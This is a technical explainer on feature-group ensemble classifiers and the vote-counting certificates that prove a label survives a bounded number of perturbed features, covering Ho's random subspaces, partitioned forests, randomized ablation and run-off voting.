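# Feature-group ensemble classifiers: how many perturbed features it takes to flip the predicted label

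## Classifiers that vote and attackers who change a few features

A feature-group ensemble is a classifier that decides by vote, with each vote depending on only part of the input. Researchers first used the idea in the 1990s to make decision trees more accurate. Since about 2019, machine-learning security researchers have used it to prove that an attacker who alters a few input values cannot change the predicted label.

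A classifier takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or label a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits. The input's features are its separately counted parts, such as the words of an email, the pixels of a picture, or the columns of a table. The number of features is d. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, every picture has d = 784 pixels.

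Most classifiers learn their rule from examples with known labels, and that rule may combine all d features in any way at all. A feature-group ensemble restricts this. Its designer picks many subsets of the features, called feature groups, and for each group a model called the base classifier turns the values in that group, and no others, into one vote for a label. The label with the most votes wins. (Papers usually call this a majority vote, though with ten labels the winner may hold well under half of the votes.)

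When a table's nine columns are split into three groups of three and each group gets one vote, someone who falsifies one column can change only one vote. If the three votes agreed, the label stays the same whatever the false value is, but if they were split two to one, a single false value may flip it.

### The sparse attacker

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier return a different label. To prove anything about such attacks one must first fix what the attacker may do. Here the attacker has a number b, the perturbation budget, and may pick any b features of the input and replace their values with anything the input format allows. In symbols, the attacker may turn the input x into any x′ with

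$$\|x'-x\|_0 = |\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}| \le b.$$

The expression counts the positions at which the two inputs differ. Mathematicians write it with a subscript 0, so an attack that changes a few features is called an ℓ0 attack. It is also called a sparse attack because few features change. For images, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) uses the term "few-pixel attack". The attacker can change a perturbed feature by any amount. For example, a pixel may go from black to white, or an income from 30,000 to zero. The defender doesn't know which features the attacker picked.

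Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* that most research on adversarial attacks has assumed an attacker who changes every feature slightly, rather than one who changes a few features. An ℓ∞ limit keeps the change to each pixel small, and an ℓ2 limit keeps the square root of the summed squared changes small. The altered picture looks the same to a person, whereas a sparse attack may be visible as a few odd dots. A guarantee against one kind of attack does not cover the other, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Faint noise spread over a digit changes all 784 pixels, far over a limit of eight, while flipping one pixel from black to white exceeds any small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit.

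An attacker can flip an unprotected classifier's label by changing a few pixels. Levine and Feizi cite a well-known attack that needed to change 8.5 pixels on average on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

For images, it is debatable which attacker is more realistic, but for much other data the number of changed features is the natural measure. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) makes this case for tables, whose columns have different types and scales. A distance that adds up changes in age, income and blood group needs a way to convert between years, euros and letters, and there is no obvious one. Counting the falsified columns avoids this problem. Text is similar, because replacing "free" with "fr3e" changes one word, but it is hard to say how large that change is. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia,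 2026) accordingly treats each word as one feature. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a sensor network in which every feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who captures a sensor there controls its feature completely, so the number of features the attacker controls is the number of sensors captured.

Counting changed features treats them all as equally hard to change, although misspelling a word takes less work than forging a fingerprint. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) still used this measure in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, arguing that relative effort is often very hard to quantify and that a designer is safer assuming the attacker can alter any feature with some work.

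An attacker can alter the input that a trained classifier has to label (a test-time attack, or evasion) or the examples used to train it (a training-time attack, or poisoning). The captured sensor allows both, because it can also supply false readings for the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd built their defence for attackers who can do both.

### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

*USAD* (2026) presents a method for detecting adversarial inputs and tests it against Sparse-PGD, a current sparse attack, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, and against a second attack with a different kind of limit. Two versions of the detector caught practically every attack. This is good evidence about those two attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, which continue to appear. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), for example, adds another attack on small sets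 of pixels. Levine and Feizi give the older example of defensive distillation, a training technique meant to protect against adversarial attacks, which a later attack defeated.

Checking every possible attack is impractical, because there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight pixels out of 784, and each choice requires checking all the possible values of those pixels. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that finding a successful sparse attack on an ensemble of decision trees is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

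A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within a stated budget changes the label. It covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the classifier. Some certificates, such as Hammoudeh and Lowd's, hold with certainty. Levine and Feizi's hold with high probability (at least 95 percent in most of their experiments), because they estimate the vote shares from a random sample of feature groups.

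The certified radius of an input is the largest number of feature changes for which a method proves that the label cannot flip. With a radius of 3, changing any three features to any values leaves the label the same, but four changes would not necessarily flip it. The radius depends on the method of proof as well as on the classifier, so a tighter proof can raise it without any change to the classifier. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of changes needed to flip the label. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi proved a median radius of 8 pixels, while their attack on the same classifier needed a median of 31. The true median number of pixels needed to flip the label lies somewhere between the two.

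A radius is also useful only if the label is correct. A classifier that calls every email legitimate has an unlimited radius on every input but is useless for filtering. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that are labeled correctly and have a radius of at least the stated budget. Levine and Feizi illustrate their definitions with five images, two misclassified and the others with radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 60 percent at a budget of one pixel, 40 percent at two, 20 percent at three and zero at four or more.

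The ideal measure here is what Calzavara and colleagues call accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that no attacker with budget b can turn into errors. Computing it exactly runs into the search problem above, but we can bound it. Sampling error aside, it is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy that remains after any particular attack.

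### From accuracy to security, 1998 to 2010

The voting scheme predates this vocabulary. A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests on its features, and a tree that fits its training examples perfectly often does worse on new ones. To address this, Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, grew many trees, each from a random selection of the features, and let them vote, an approach she had first proposed in *Random Decision Forests*. Each forest had a hundred trees, each grown from a random half of the features. On four public datasets with between 9 and 180 features, the forests classified new data more accurately than a single tree that could use all the features.

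Ho noted in passing that a tree gives the same answer for any two points that differ only in the features left out of that tree. She used this to help explain why the trees generalise in different ways. It also means that an attacker cannot change a tree's vote by changing only the features left out of it.

In *Attribute bagging*, Bryll, Gutierrez-Osuna and Quek (2003) studied how large the feature subsets should be. They used 28 features computed from images of hands in 20 poses. For each subset size from 1 to 25, they drew 25 random subsets, trained a tree on each and let the trees vote, repeating this 30 times. With 13 features per tree, the vote was right on 97.2 percent of the test images, compared with 92.3 percent for one tree using all 28. Accuracy changed little between 8 and 18 features per tree but dropped for very small subsets, whose trees were too crude.

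But a subset size that is good for accuracy can also help an attacker, which Bryll and colleagues had no reason to consider. When every subset contains 13 of the 28 features, a feature appears on average in almost half of the subsets, so one falsified value can affect almost half of the votes.

Biggio and colleagues, who worked on spam filters, wanted to measure how much effort it takes to evade a classifier. In 2009 they defined a classifier's "hardness of evasion" as the expected minimum number of features the attacker has to modify. Suppose a filter runs a list of yes-or-no tests and reports spam when at least t of them come out positive. To get a message with k ≥ t positive tests through, the spammer has to turn at least k − t + 1 of them negative. If the threshold is three and seven tests are positive, the spammer has to change five. The hardness of evasion is the average of this number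 over spam messages, counting those that already get through as zero.

They then compared one such filter, using all the features, with ensembles of two to five filters, each using a separate share of the features. An ensemble labelled a message spam if any member did. A spammer therefore has to evade every member that would label the message spam, so the minimum number of features to change for the ensemble is the sum of the minimums for its members. In a numerical comparison with 300 features, the ensembles were harder to evade than the single filter but less accurate on unaltered messages. Both effects grew with the number of members.

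Biggio and colleagues' comparison assumes that features are independent and equally informative, but they found that the tests in SpamAssassin, a widely known open-source filter, are neither. The any-member rule also protects only against spam passing as legitimate, since changing a single feature can be enough to get a legitimate message marked as spam. Plurality voting, in which the most common label wins, does not have this asymmetry built in.

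A year later, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) studied Ho's method itself in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*. They considered linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If a few features have most of the weight, an attacker needs to change only those. They reasoned that combining many linear classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the features, might spread the weight more evenly and so force the attacker to change more features. They tested this on spam filtering, along with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the training examples instead of a random subset of the features.

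By 2010 researchers were already counting the features an attacker must change, but they reported the count as an average or as the outcome of an experiment. With the filter that counts positive tests, there is also a guarantee for each message marked as spam, which stays marked as spam after any number of changes below k − t + 1. This is effectively a certificate, though it wasn't called one. The guarantee is possible because the filter's rule is so simple, and there is no such formula for a neural network.

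The formula applies again when the classifier votes over feature groups, because we can count the votes. A vote can change only if its group contains a perturbed feature, however the base classifier works internally. Wang and Jia point out that the method therefore only needs to query the base model, so it works with models of very different design. The remaining problem is to work out, from the votes on an input, how few changed features could flip the result.

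## How the feature groups and their classifiers are built

To count votes, we need to know exactly which votes there are. A feature-group ensemble consists of G feature groups S₁, …, S_G, each a subset of the feature numbers 1 to d, together with a base classifier h_j for each group and a rule for ties. Write x_{S_j} for the values that the input x has at the positions in S_j. The number of votes for a label c is

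$$n_c(x) = |\{\,j : h_j(x_{S_j}) = c\,\}|,$$

and the ensemble returns the label with the largest n_c(x).

Hammoudeh and Lowd number the labels and break ties in favor of the lowest number. Calzavara and colleagues use only two labels, +1 and −1, and return +1 if the votes sum to more than zero, so a tie goes to −1. Any deterministic rule works, but breaking ties at random could change the label from one run to the next with no attacker involved.

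### Three ways to form the groups

The simplest design puts each feature in exactly one group. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, feature partition aggregation, works this way. When they know nothing about the features, they assign the features at random to groups whose sizes differ by at most one. They then use the same groups for every training example and every input.

For images, they prefer a "strided" partition, which puts every G-th pixel into the same group, where G is the number of groups. With 12 features and four groups, this gives {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10}, {3, 7, 11} and {4, 8, 12}. Neighbouring pixels hold much the same information, so a group provides more information when its pixels are spread over the whole picture. Even spacing also gives every group some pixels from the middle, which tends to matter most. Their MNIST ensemble with the largest median radius has 60 groups of 13 or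 14 pixels each. The number of groups needs some care. MNIST pictures are 28 pixels wide, so with 28 groups, each group would be a single column of pixels, and the columns at the edge hold hardly any ink.

Any split loses information about how features combine. If height and weight end up in different groups, no base classifier can compute body mass index. Some splits lose more than others, so a designer who makes only one may get a bad one.

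Calzavara and colleagues therefore pool several random splits in their Feature Partitioned Forest. The designer chooses a budget b to defend against and a number of rounds R, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Split the features at random into 2b + 1 disjoint groups of nearly equal size.
2. Train one decision tree on each group, using only that group's columns of the training data.
3. Let these 2b + 1 trees vote on the training examples. If they are right more often than a classifier that always returns the most common label, keep them. Otherwise discard them all and go back to step 1.
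4. Start again with a new split, until R sets of trees have passed.

The resulting forest has R(2b + 1) trees. For example, on a wine dataset with 13 features, a forest with b = 2 and 60 rounds has five groups of two or three features in each round, and 300 trees in total. In each round, b perturbed features can lie in at most b of the 2b + 1 groups, so a majority of that round's trees keep their votes. Ho's random subsets do not guarantee this, because a feature can by chance end up in every subset.

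The acceptance test in step 3 has a low threshold, because the most common label covers 73 percent of the wines and only 53 percent of the handwritten zeros and ones. The test is meant to reject splits in which some groups have no useful features. It does not affect the guarantee about unaffected trees, which holds for any split. As written, the loop has no limit, so it would run forever if the features were too weak for any split to pass.

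Calzavara and colleagues count the votes in two ways. The flat version pools all R(2b + 1) trees in one vote, while the hierarchical version takes a vote within each round and then a vote among the rounds. The two can give different labels. Suppose there are three rounds of three trees, and the trees vote +1, +1, −1 in each of the first two rounds and −1, −1, −1 in the third. The flat vote is five to four for −1, but the hierarchical vote is two to one for +1. Only the flat version fits the definition above, which gives each group one equal vote.

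Levine and Feizi's method, which they call randomized ablation, uses every possible group of k features. There are

$$G = \binom{d}{k}$$

of these. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi got their best results with k = 45, which gives more than 10⁷³ groups. Nobody can collect that many votes, so they draw random groups instead. A first sample of 1,000 groups shows which label leads, and a second sample of 10,000 gives a lower bound on that label's share of all the votes. The second sample has to be fresh, because the leading label in a sample owes its lead partly to luck and its share there is on average too high. If the top labels are too close for the sample to separate, the classifier abstains. With k = 45 it abstained on 0.45 percent of the MNIST test images.

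### One model per group or one model for all

Hammoudeh and Lowd train a separate model for each of their 60 groups. Each model only ever receives its own group's columns. With 10⁷³ groups this is impossible, so Levine and Feizi train one neural network and use it for every group. They give it the image with all but k pixels masked. During training they repeatedly pick a new random set of k pixels to leave unmasked, using the same k as at prediction time.

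The shared model is faster to train than the ensemble but slower at prediction. On MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd's 60 small networks took about ten times as long to train as one network for randomized ablation, although they can train in parallel. Their ensemble took about 0.003 seconds to classify a picture with 60 evaluations, whereas an improved version of randomized ablation took 0.68 seconds to evaluate 100,000 masked copies.

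Separate models also let the designer use any learning method. Hammoudeh and Lowd used boosted decision trees for their tabular data, and they note that randomized ablation generally rules these out. Randomized ablation keeps producing new masked copies of each example during training. A neural network can learn from this changing stream, but standard tree-growing programs need a fixed dataset.

Whether the groups have separate models or share one also determines which attacks the ensemble can withstand. Only one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's models trains on any given column, so an attacker who falsifies one column of the training data leaves the other models unchanged. A shared model trains on all the columns, so one falsified column could alter its votes for every group. Randomized ablation uses a shared model, which is why its certificates cover only test-time attacks.

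A shared model needs no special training. Wang and Jia allow for an off-the-shelf text classifier that receives sentences with most of the words masked. The certificate is equally valid, but a model that hasn't been trained on heavily masked text may classify it poorly. For this reason, *RobustMask* (2025), which presents a defence for search rankings, fine-tunes its ranking model on masked text.

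### Encoding a missing value

Hammoudeh and Lowd set every pixel outside a model's group to 0, which is also the value of black. This does no harm, because for a given model the same pixels are set to 0 in every picture.

With a shared model, the missing positions change from group to group, so a 0 could mean either a black pixel or a missing one. Most of an MNIST image is black background. If all 45 pixels in a group were black, the network's input would be all zeros, and the 45 black pixels would be indistinguishable from the missing ones.

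Levine and Feizi therefore introduce a separate symbol, NULL, for a missing pixel. Keeping only positions 2, 4 and 5 of the tiny picture (0, 1, 1, 0, 1) gives (NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1). A neural network needs numbers, so they encode each grey level s, from 0 for black to 1 for white, as the pair (s, 1 − s):

| Pixel | Encoding |
|---|---|
| black | (0, 1) |
| medium grey | (0.5, 0.5) |
| white | (1, 0) |
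| NULL | (0, 0) |

The two numbers add up to 1 for every real pixel and to 0 for a missing one (NULL). If we measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in the two numbers, NULL is equally far from every shade, so the encoding doesn't bias the network toward treating it as a particular shade. Colour pictures use six numbers per pixel instead of three.

They also tried the simpler method of filling the missing pixels with the average pixel value of the training set. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.7 to 96.3 percent and the median radius from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by half a percentage point and the median radius stayed at 7. They attribute the small loss to the average being a dark grey that few real pixels have, so the network can still distinguish missing pixels from real ones.

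Filling the gaps with random values, as Lee and colleagues do, works much worse. Their method's median radius on MNIST was 4 pixels, half that of Levine and Feizi's. Random filling loses information because nothing marks which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated the loss for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, assuming that all pixel values were equally likely. When both methods keep about a tenth of the values, the masked picture carries 116,168 bits of information about the original, and the randomly filled one about 50,590.

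Tables need the same distinction, since an income of zero is different from an unknown income. According to *Advanced Topics*, part of the manual for the widely used decision-tree library LightGBM, missing entries are "not a number" by default and differ from zero. An optional setting merges the two. Sparse tables record only some of their entries, and by default LightGBM treats the unrecorded ones as zeros. A designer who hides a column by leaving it out of a sparse table therefore fills it with zeros instead of marking it as missing.

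For text, a special mask token usually replaces each removed word. In *RobustMask*'s example, keeping words 1, 2 and 5 of the text "A B G H E J" leaves A, B, two masks, E and a final mask.

A poor encoding of missing features makes the votes less accurate, but it does not invalidate the certificate. Even if missing pixels are encoded as black, the masked picture depends only on the values in the group.

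### A vote may depend only on its own group's values

Every certificate for these ensembles rests on that last point. Let v_j(x) be the vote that the running program actually produces for group j on the input x. For any two inputs x and x′, the program must satisfy

$$x_{S_j} = x'_{S_j} \;\Rightarrow\; v_j(x) = v_j(x').$$

Each group's vote is a fixed function of the feature values in that group. An attacker can therefore change only the votes of exposed groups, those with at least one perturbed feature, and some of those votes may stay the same. In randomized ablation, for example, if a group contains none of the perturbed pixels, the masked copies of x and x′ are identical, so the network returns the same label for both.

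Here "fixed" means deterministic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which studies a related ensemble whose members each train on a subset of the examples rather than of the features, requires only that the base classifier be deterministic. Neural network training normally uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, remove this randomness by sorting the examples before training and using each group's number as its random seed. This precaution matters against a training-time attacker because the certificate compares models trained on clean data with models trained on falsified data, and the groups without a falsified column have to produce the same model both times. It is unnecessary against a test-time attacker because the models are already trained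 when the attack begins.

Random sampling of groups is compatible with the property. Chance decides which groups vote, but once a group is drawn, its vote is fixed.

Programs often rescale an input before classifying it. If they do this using statistics of the whole input and mask features afterwards, one perturbed feature could change every group's vote, and a certificate that assumes otherwise would be invalid. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization*, for instance, subtracts the average of all the values in an image from each value and divides by their standard deviation, so changing one pixel shifts the values that reach every group. scikit-learn's *Normalizer* has the same effect on tables and text because it rescales each row to length 1. The row (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), but if an attacker replaces the 4 with a 0, the row becomes (1, 0). The first value rises from 0.6 to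 1 even though the attacker didn't change the 3.

The designer can avoid this leak by scaling with constants computed beforehand from the training data, or by masking first and computing the statistic from the group's own values. The leak can also occur inside a neural network that uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer. In training mode, this layer rescales its inputs using the other examples in the same batch. If the batch consists of masked copies of one picture, each vote depends on pixels from other groups.

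The feature groups should be chosen without looking at the input. If they were built around the most informative pixels of each picture, an attacker who changed one pixel might also change which pixels count as informative, and so change the membership of many groups at once. The votes on x and x′ would then come from two different ensembles, and we would learn nothing by comparing them group by group.

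Researchers have made a similar mistake in randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that methods that adapt the noise to the input lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were not justified. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the proof requires the original and perturbed inputs to go through the same classifier with the same noise distribution.

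A mask that depends on the input can reveal the label by itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If a program masks the object's pixels, a model can predict the label from the mask's position alone.

Using the training data to choose feature groups is safe against test-time attacks, because the groups are fixed before the attacker acts. The acceptance test in the Feature Partitioned Forest is therefore safe for its intended purpose, but a training-time attacker could falsify one column to influence which splits pass.

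In the *RobustMask* example, every masked copy reveals that the text has six words. This does no harm if the attacker can only replace words, because the length stays the same. But if the attacker can insert a word, every group gets an extra position and every vote may change.

Replacing a word can cause the same problem, because language models split words into smaller pieces. A model might keep "free" as one piece but split "fr3e" into three. If the program masks each piece separately, the number of masks changes from one to three in every group that leaves the word out. Using one mask per word prevents this.

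To deal with insertion and reordering, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, drop the words outside a group instead of masking them. They then sort the remaining words by a fixed word number, so that neither the length of the text nor its order reaches the base classifier. (Their groups also depend on the words themselves rather than on positions.)

### An example with 12 features

Take an input with 12 features and two labels, A and B, with ties going to A. The all-subsets ensemble with k = 3 has

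$$\binom{12}{3} = 220$$

groups. Suppose that on this input a group votes B when it contains at least two of features 1, 2 and 3, and otherwise votes A. This could happen if the values of those three features point to B and the other nine point to A.

Exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 appear in 27 groups, because there are three ways to pick the two and nine choices for the remaining member. These 27 groups and the group {1, 2, 3} vote B, so B gets 28 votes. The other 192 groups vote A, so the ensemble returns A.

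These are the votes on the unaltered input only. An exposed group's vote after an attack is left unspecified, because a certificate has to hold whatever the base classifiers output for the new values.

The same features can instead be split into the four disjoint groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. Under the same voting rule, the first group votes B and the other three vote A, so A wins three to one. With the evenly spaced groups {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10}, {3, 7, 11} and {4, 8, 12}, no group would contain more than one of features 1, 2 and 3, and A would get all four votes.

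## How many votes must change to flip the label

In the 12-feature example with all 220 groups, label A wins by 192 votes to 28. The vote gap (the winner's votes minus the rival's) is 164. Each time a group switches its vote from A to B, A loses one vote and B gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. After 82 switches each label has 110 votes, and the ensemble still returns A because ties go to A. The 83rd switch puts B ahead by 111 to 109, and the label flips.

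An attacker must change at least 83 of the 220 groups' votes to flip this label. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the predicted label's votes and the runner-up's by at most two, so the number of changed votes must be at least half the gap. If an attack flips the label with 83 changes, the other 137 groups still vote as they did before.

The number of features an attacker must perturb to reach 83 groups depends on how the groups overlap. If this label flips, the half-gap rule implies that at least 83 groups contain a perturbed feature, which helps in tracing the attack.

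### Counting ties exactly

Suppose the labels have numbers and the lower number wins a tie, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble. Let c\* be the winning label and c a rival. After m votes switch from c\* to c, the gap is

$$n_{c^*}(x) - n_c(x) - 2m.$$

If c\* has the lower number, it still wins as long as this is at least 0. If c has the lower number, c\* needs a gap of at least 1. Solving for m in both cases gives the largest number of changed votes that c\* is certain to survive against c:

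$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{c^*}(x) - n_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[c < c^*]}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term **1**[c < c\*] is 1 if the rival label c has a lower number than c\* and 0 otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The label flips if M + 1 votes switch from c\* to c.

Hammoudeh and Lowd prove this formula as their Theorem 3, with the runner-up as the rival. It has the same form as Levine and Feizi's certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation, which groups training examples instead of features. The feature groups in Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble are disjoint, so one perturbed feature can change only one vote, and M is the certified radius.

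Checking the runner-up is enough, because no other label can overtake c\* with fewer switches. Labels with fewer votes start further behind, and winning ties against c\* doesn't give them an advantage over a runner-up that loses ties. If such a label trails the runner-up by one vote, it has to draw level with c\* while the runner-up has to get one vote ahead, so both need the same number of switches.

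In the example, A wins ties, so M = ⌊164/2⌋ = 82. If ties went to B instead, M would be ⌊163/2⌋ = 81 and the 82nd switch would flip the label. The tie rule matters only when the gap is even. A gap of 5 gives M = 2 under either rule, because switching votes from A to B takes the gap from 5 to 3 to 1 to −1, skipping zero.

Sometimes whoever computes the certificate does not know the tie rule. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which deals with attacks confined to one patch of an image, handles this by assuming that the true label loses every tie. For the vote above, this gives a certificate of 81 changes. The assumption lowers the certified number of changes by at most one.

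Vote shares are easier to work with for a sampled ensemble. With G groups, one changed vote closes the gap between two shares by at most 2/G, as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* notes for its own ensemble. In the example, A has 87.3 percent of the votes and B has 12.7 percent, so the attacker must change the votes of at least 37.3 percent of the groups to create a tie.

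### Votes for a third label

With ten digits to choose from, a vote that leaves the winner need not go to the runner-up. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, go through every kind of change and its effect on the gap between two labels. If A is the winner, B the rival and C any other label, the effects are:

| Change of one vote | Effect on the gap between A and B |
|---|---|
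| from A to B | falls by 2 |
| from A to C | falls by 1 |
| from C to B | falls by 1 |
| from C to a fourth label | none |
| from B to C, or from C to A | rises by 1 |
| from B to A | rises by 2 |

No change in the table closes the gap by more than two votes, so the minimum number of changes is still half the gap. Changes that close the gap by one can also flip the label, but more of them are needed. Suppose 100 groups give A 45 votes, B 35 and C 20, with ties going to A. Switching six votes from A to B is enough, leaving A with 39 and B with 41. If the attacker can only move votes from A to C, it takes eleven, and B wins without gaining any votes because A has 34, B has 35 and C has 31. Moving eleven votes from C to B also works, giving B 46 votes to A's 45.

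A certificate must hold even if every changed vote goes where it helps flip the label fastest, though a real attacker may have little control over where votes go. Falsified pixels might change one group's vote from 7 to 1 and another's from 7 to 9. Flipping the label can therefore take many more changed votes than M + 1.

A third label can also overtake both of the others while the attacker is trying to make B win. The rule still holds, because the label has flipped anyway. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the fewest changes needed to make some rival the overall winner equal the fewest needed to put some rival ahead of the original winner. It is therefore enough to compare the original winner with each rival separately.

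Mohgaonkar and colleagues also question the pessimistic assumption in certificates of this kind that an attacker can always flip a vote with one change. They study attackers who falsify the labels of training examples, with each base classifier trained on its own share of the examples. They analyse the base classifiers to calculate how many false labels it takes to flip each vote. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 classifiers analysed this way withstood up to 26.5 percent more false labels, in the median, than one of 1,000 classifiers certified by counting votes alone.

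When some votes are known to take more false labels to change than others, the attack that needs the fewest false labels may change more votes than the half-gap rule requires. Suppose turning a vote from A to B takes five false labels and turning one from C to B takes one. Changing two votes from C closes the gap between A and B by two and takes two false labels, while changing a single vote from A closes it by the same amount but takes five. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore minimise the total number of false labels over all combinations of votes, which they show is possible in polynomial time. The half-gap rule still gives the minimum number of votes, but that number no longer determines how many false labels the attacker needs.

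### A majority of unchanged votes is not enough

The Feature Partitioned Forest instead relies on the fact that perturbing b features leaves at least b + 1 of the 2b + 1 votes in each round unchanged.

The label can flip even when most of the votes stay the same. Take b = 2, which gives five groups, and suppose they vote three to two for A. Perturbing one feature in one of the three groups that voted for A can switch that group's vote to B, making the result three to two for B. The other four votes are unchanged, but two of them were already for B.

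The half-gap rule shows how much each vote for the other label costs:

| Vote among five groups | Vote changes the label is certain to survive |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

If there are two labels and the winner has w of the 2b + 1 votes, the gap is 2w − 2b − 1 and M is w − b − 1. M reaches b only when w = 2b + 1, so a single set of 2b + 1 trees guarantees the label against the full budget only when the trees are unanimous.

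*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) includes a proposition that a vote among five classifiers keeps its outcome if at least three of the classifiers that voted for the winning label don't change their votes. Those three are a majority whatever the other two do. Three unchanged votes may not be enough if some of them were for the losing label.

Calzavara and colleagues define a forest as robust if, for every input and every attack within the budget, more than half of its trees give the same answer before and after the attack. They then prove that their algorithm always builds a robust forest. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the forest's label stays the same. In their introduction, they go further and state that an attacker "has no chance" against the whole ensemble if most trees classify the input accurately. This is wrong about the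 label, and the three-to-two vote is a counterexample.

Later in the paper, they qualify this claim by saying that the trees are unlikely to all be perfectly accurate, and that if some are wrong before the attack, harming fewer than half may be enough to flip the label. The proposition by itself does not show whether any particular input is safe, so they add a separate certification step that examines the trees' answers on each input.

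With several rounds of trees, the vote need not be unanimous for the label to be safe, but the lead must still be large. The wine forest has 60 rounds of five trees and a budget of two features. Two perturbed features can change at most two trees per round, or 120 of the 300. If 270 trees vote for one label and 30 for the other, 120 switches produce a tie at 150 each. Ties go to −1 in this forest, so by this count −1 needs at least 270 votes to be safe and +1 needs at least 271, or about 90 percent of the trees.

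This calculation is for the flat vote. The hierarchical vote, taken round by round, does better on the same trees. A unanimous round keeps its label when two features are perturbed, so 31 unanimous rounds for +1 protect the label regardless of the other 29. If those 29 rounds split three to two for +1, only 242 of the 300 trees vote +1, which is too few for the flat vote. The hierarchical vote also protects the label whenever the flat vote does, because the flat vote needs at least 271 votes for +1. At most 29 trees then vote −1, so at least 31 rounds must be unanimous.

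### Run-off voting

Under plurality voting, the certificate depends only on the winner's and the runner-up's votes. Everything cast for other labels is wasted, and with ten labels that can be a large part of the total. Rezaei and colleagues put these votes to use with a second round. A neural network usually gives every label a score, called a logit, and votes for the label with the highest one. Their run-off uses the scores as follows:

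1. Each base classifier votes for its highest-scoring label, and the two labels with the most votes go through.
2. Each base classifier then votes for whichever of those two labels has the higher score, and the label with more votes wins.

Rezaei and colleagues designed run-off voting for ensembles whose members train on different examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted it to those whose members train on disjoint feature groups. It requires no retraining, and with only two labels it gives the same result as plurality voting.

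Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the gain with four models, each of which receives one feature and scores three labels:

| Model | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Label 0 has two votes and the other labels have one each. Under plurality voting, the certified radius is ⌊1/2⌋ = 0, and switching one vote from 0 to 1 makes label 1 the winner. Under run-off voting, labels 0 and 1 advance to the second round because the tie between 1 and 2 goes to the lower number. Model 1 voted for label 2 in the first round, but it scores 0 above 1, so label 0 wins the second round three to one. Changing one vote in that round produces at worst a tie, which label 0 wins.

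That alone does not prove a radius of 1, because an attacker can also interfere with the first round. The run-off winner can lose in two ways.

One way to flip the label is to make the winner lose the second round. If the opponent is the original other finalist, the half-gap rule applies directly to the second-round votes. A different opponent must first displace that finalist in round one and then beat the winner in round two, so whichever step needs more changes sets the number. An attacker may take votes away from the runner-up to let in a label that does better against the winner. In the four-model example, label 2 can take label 1's place after a single change. But label 0 also leads label 2 by three to one when the models choose between those two, so it survives one change here as well.

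The winner can also drop out in round one, if two other labels both overtake it. A vote that switches from the winner to one of them closes that gap by two and the gap to the other by one. Let p and q be the two gaps, each already reduced by 1 if the rival would win a tie. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the number of changes the winner survives, D(p, q), with the recursion

$$D(p,q) = 1 + \min\{D(p-2,\,q-1),\; D(p-1,\,q-2)\}.$$

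The recursion stops with D = 0 when the larger of p and q is at most 1, except at p = q = 1, where it takes one more step and gives D = 1.

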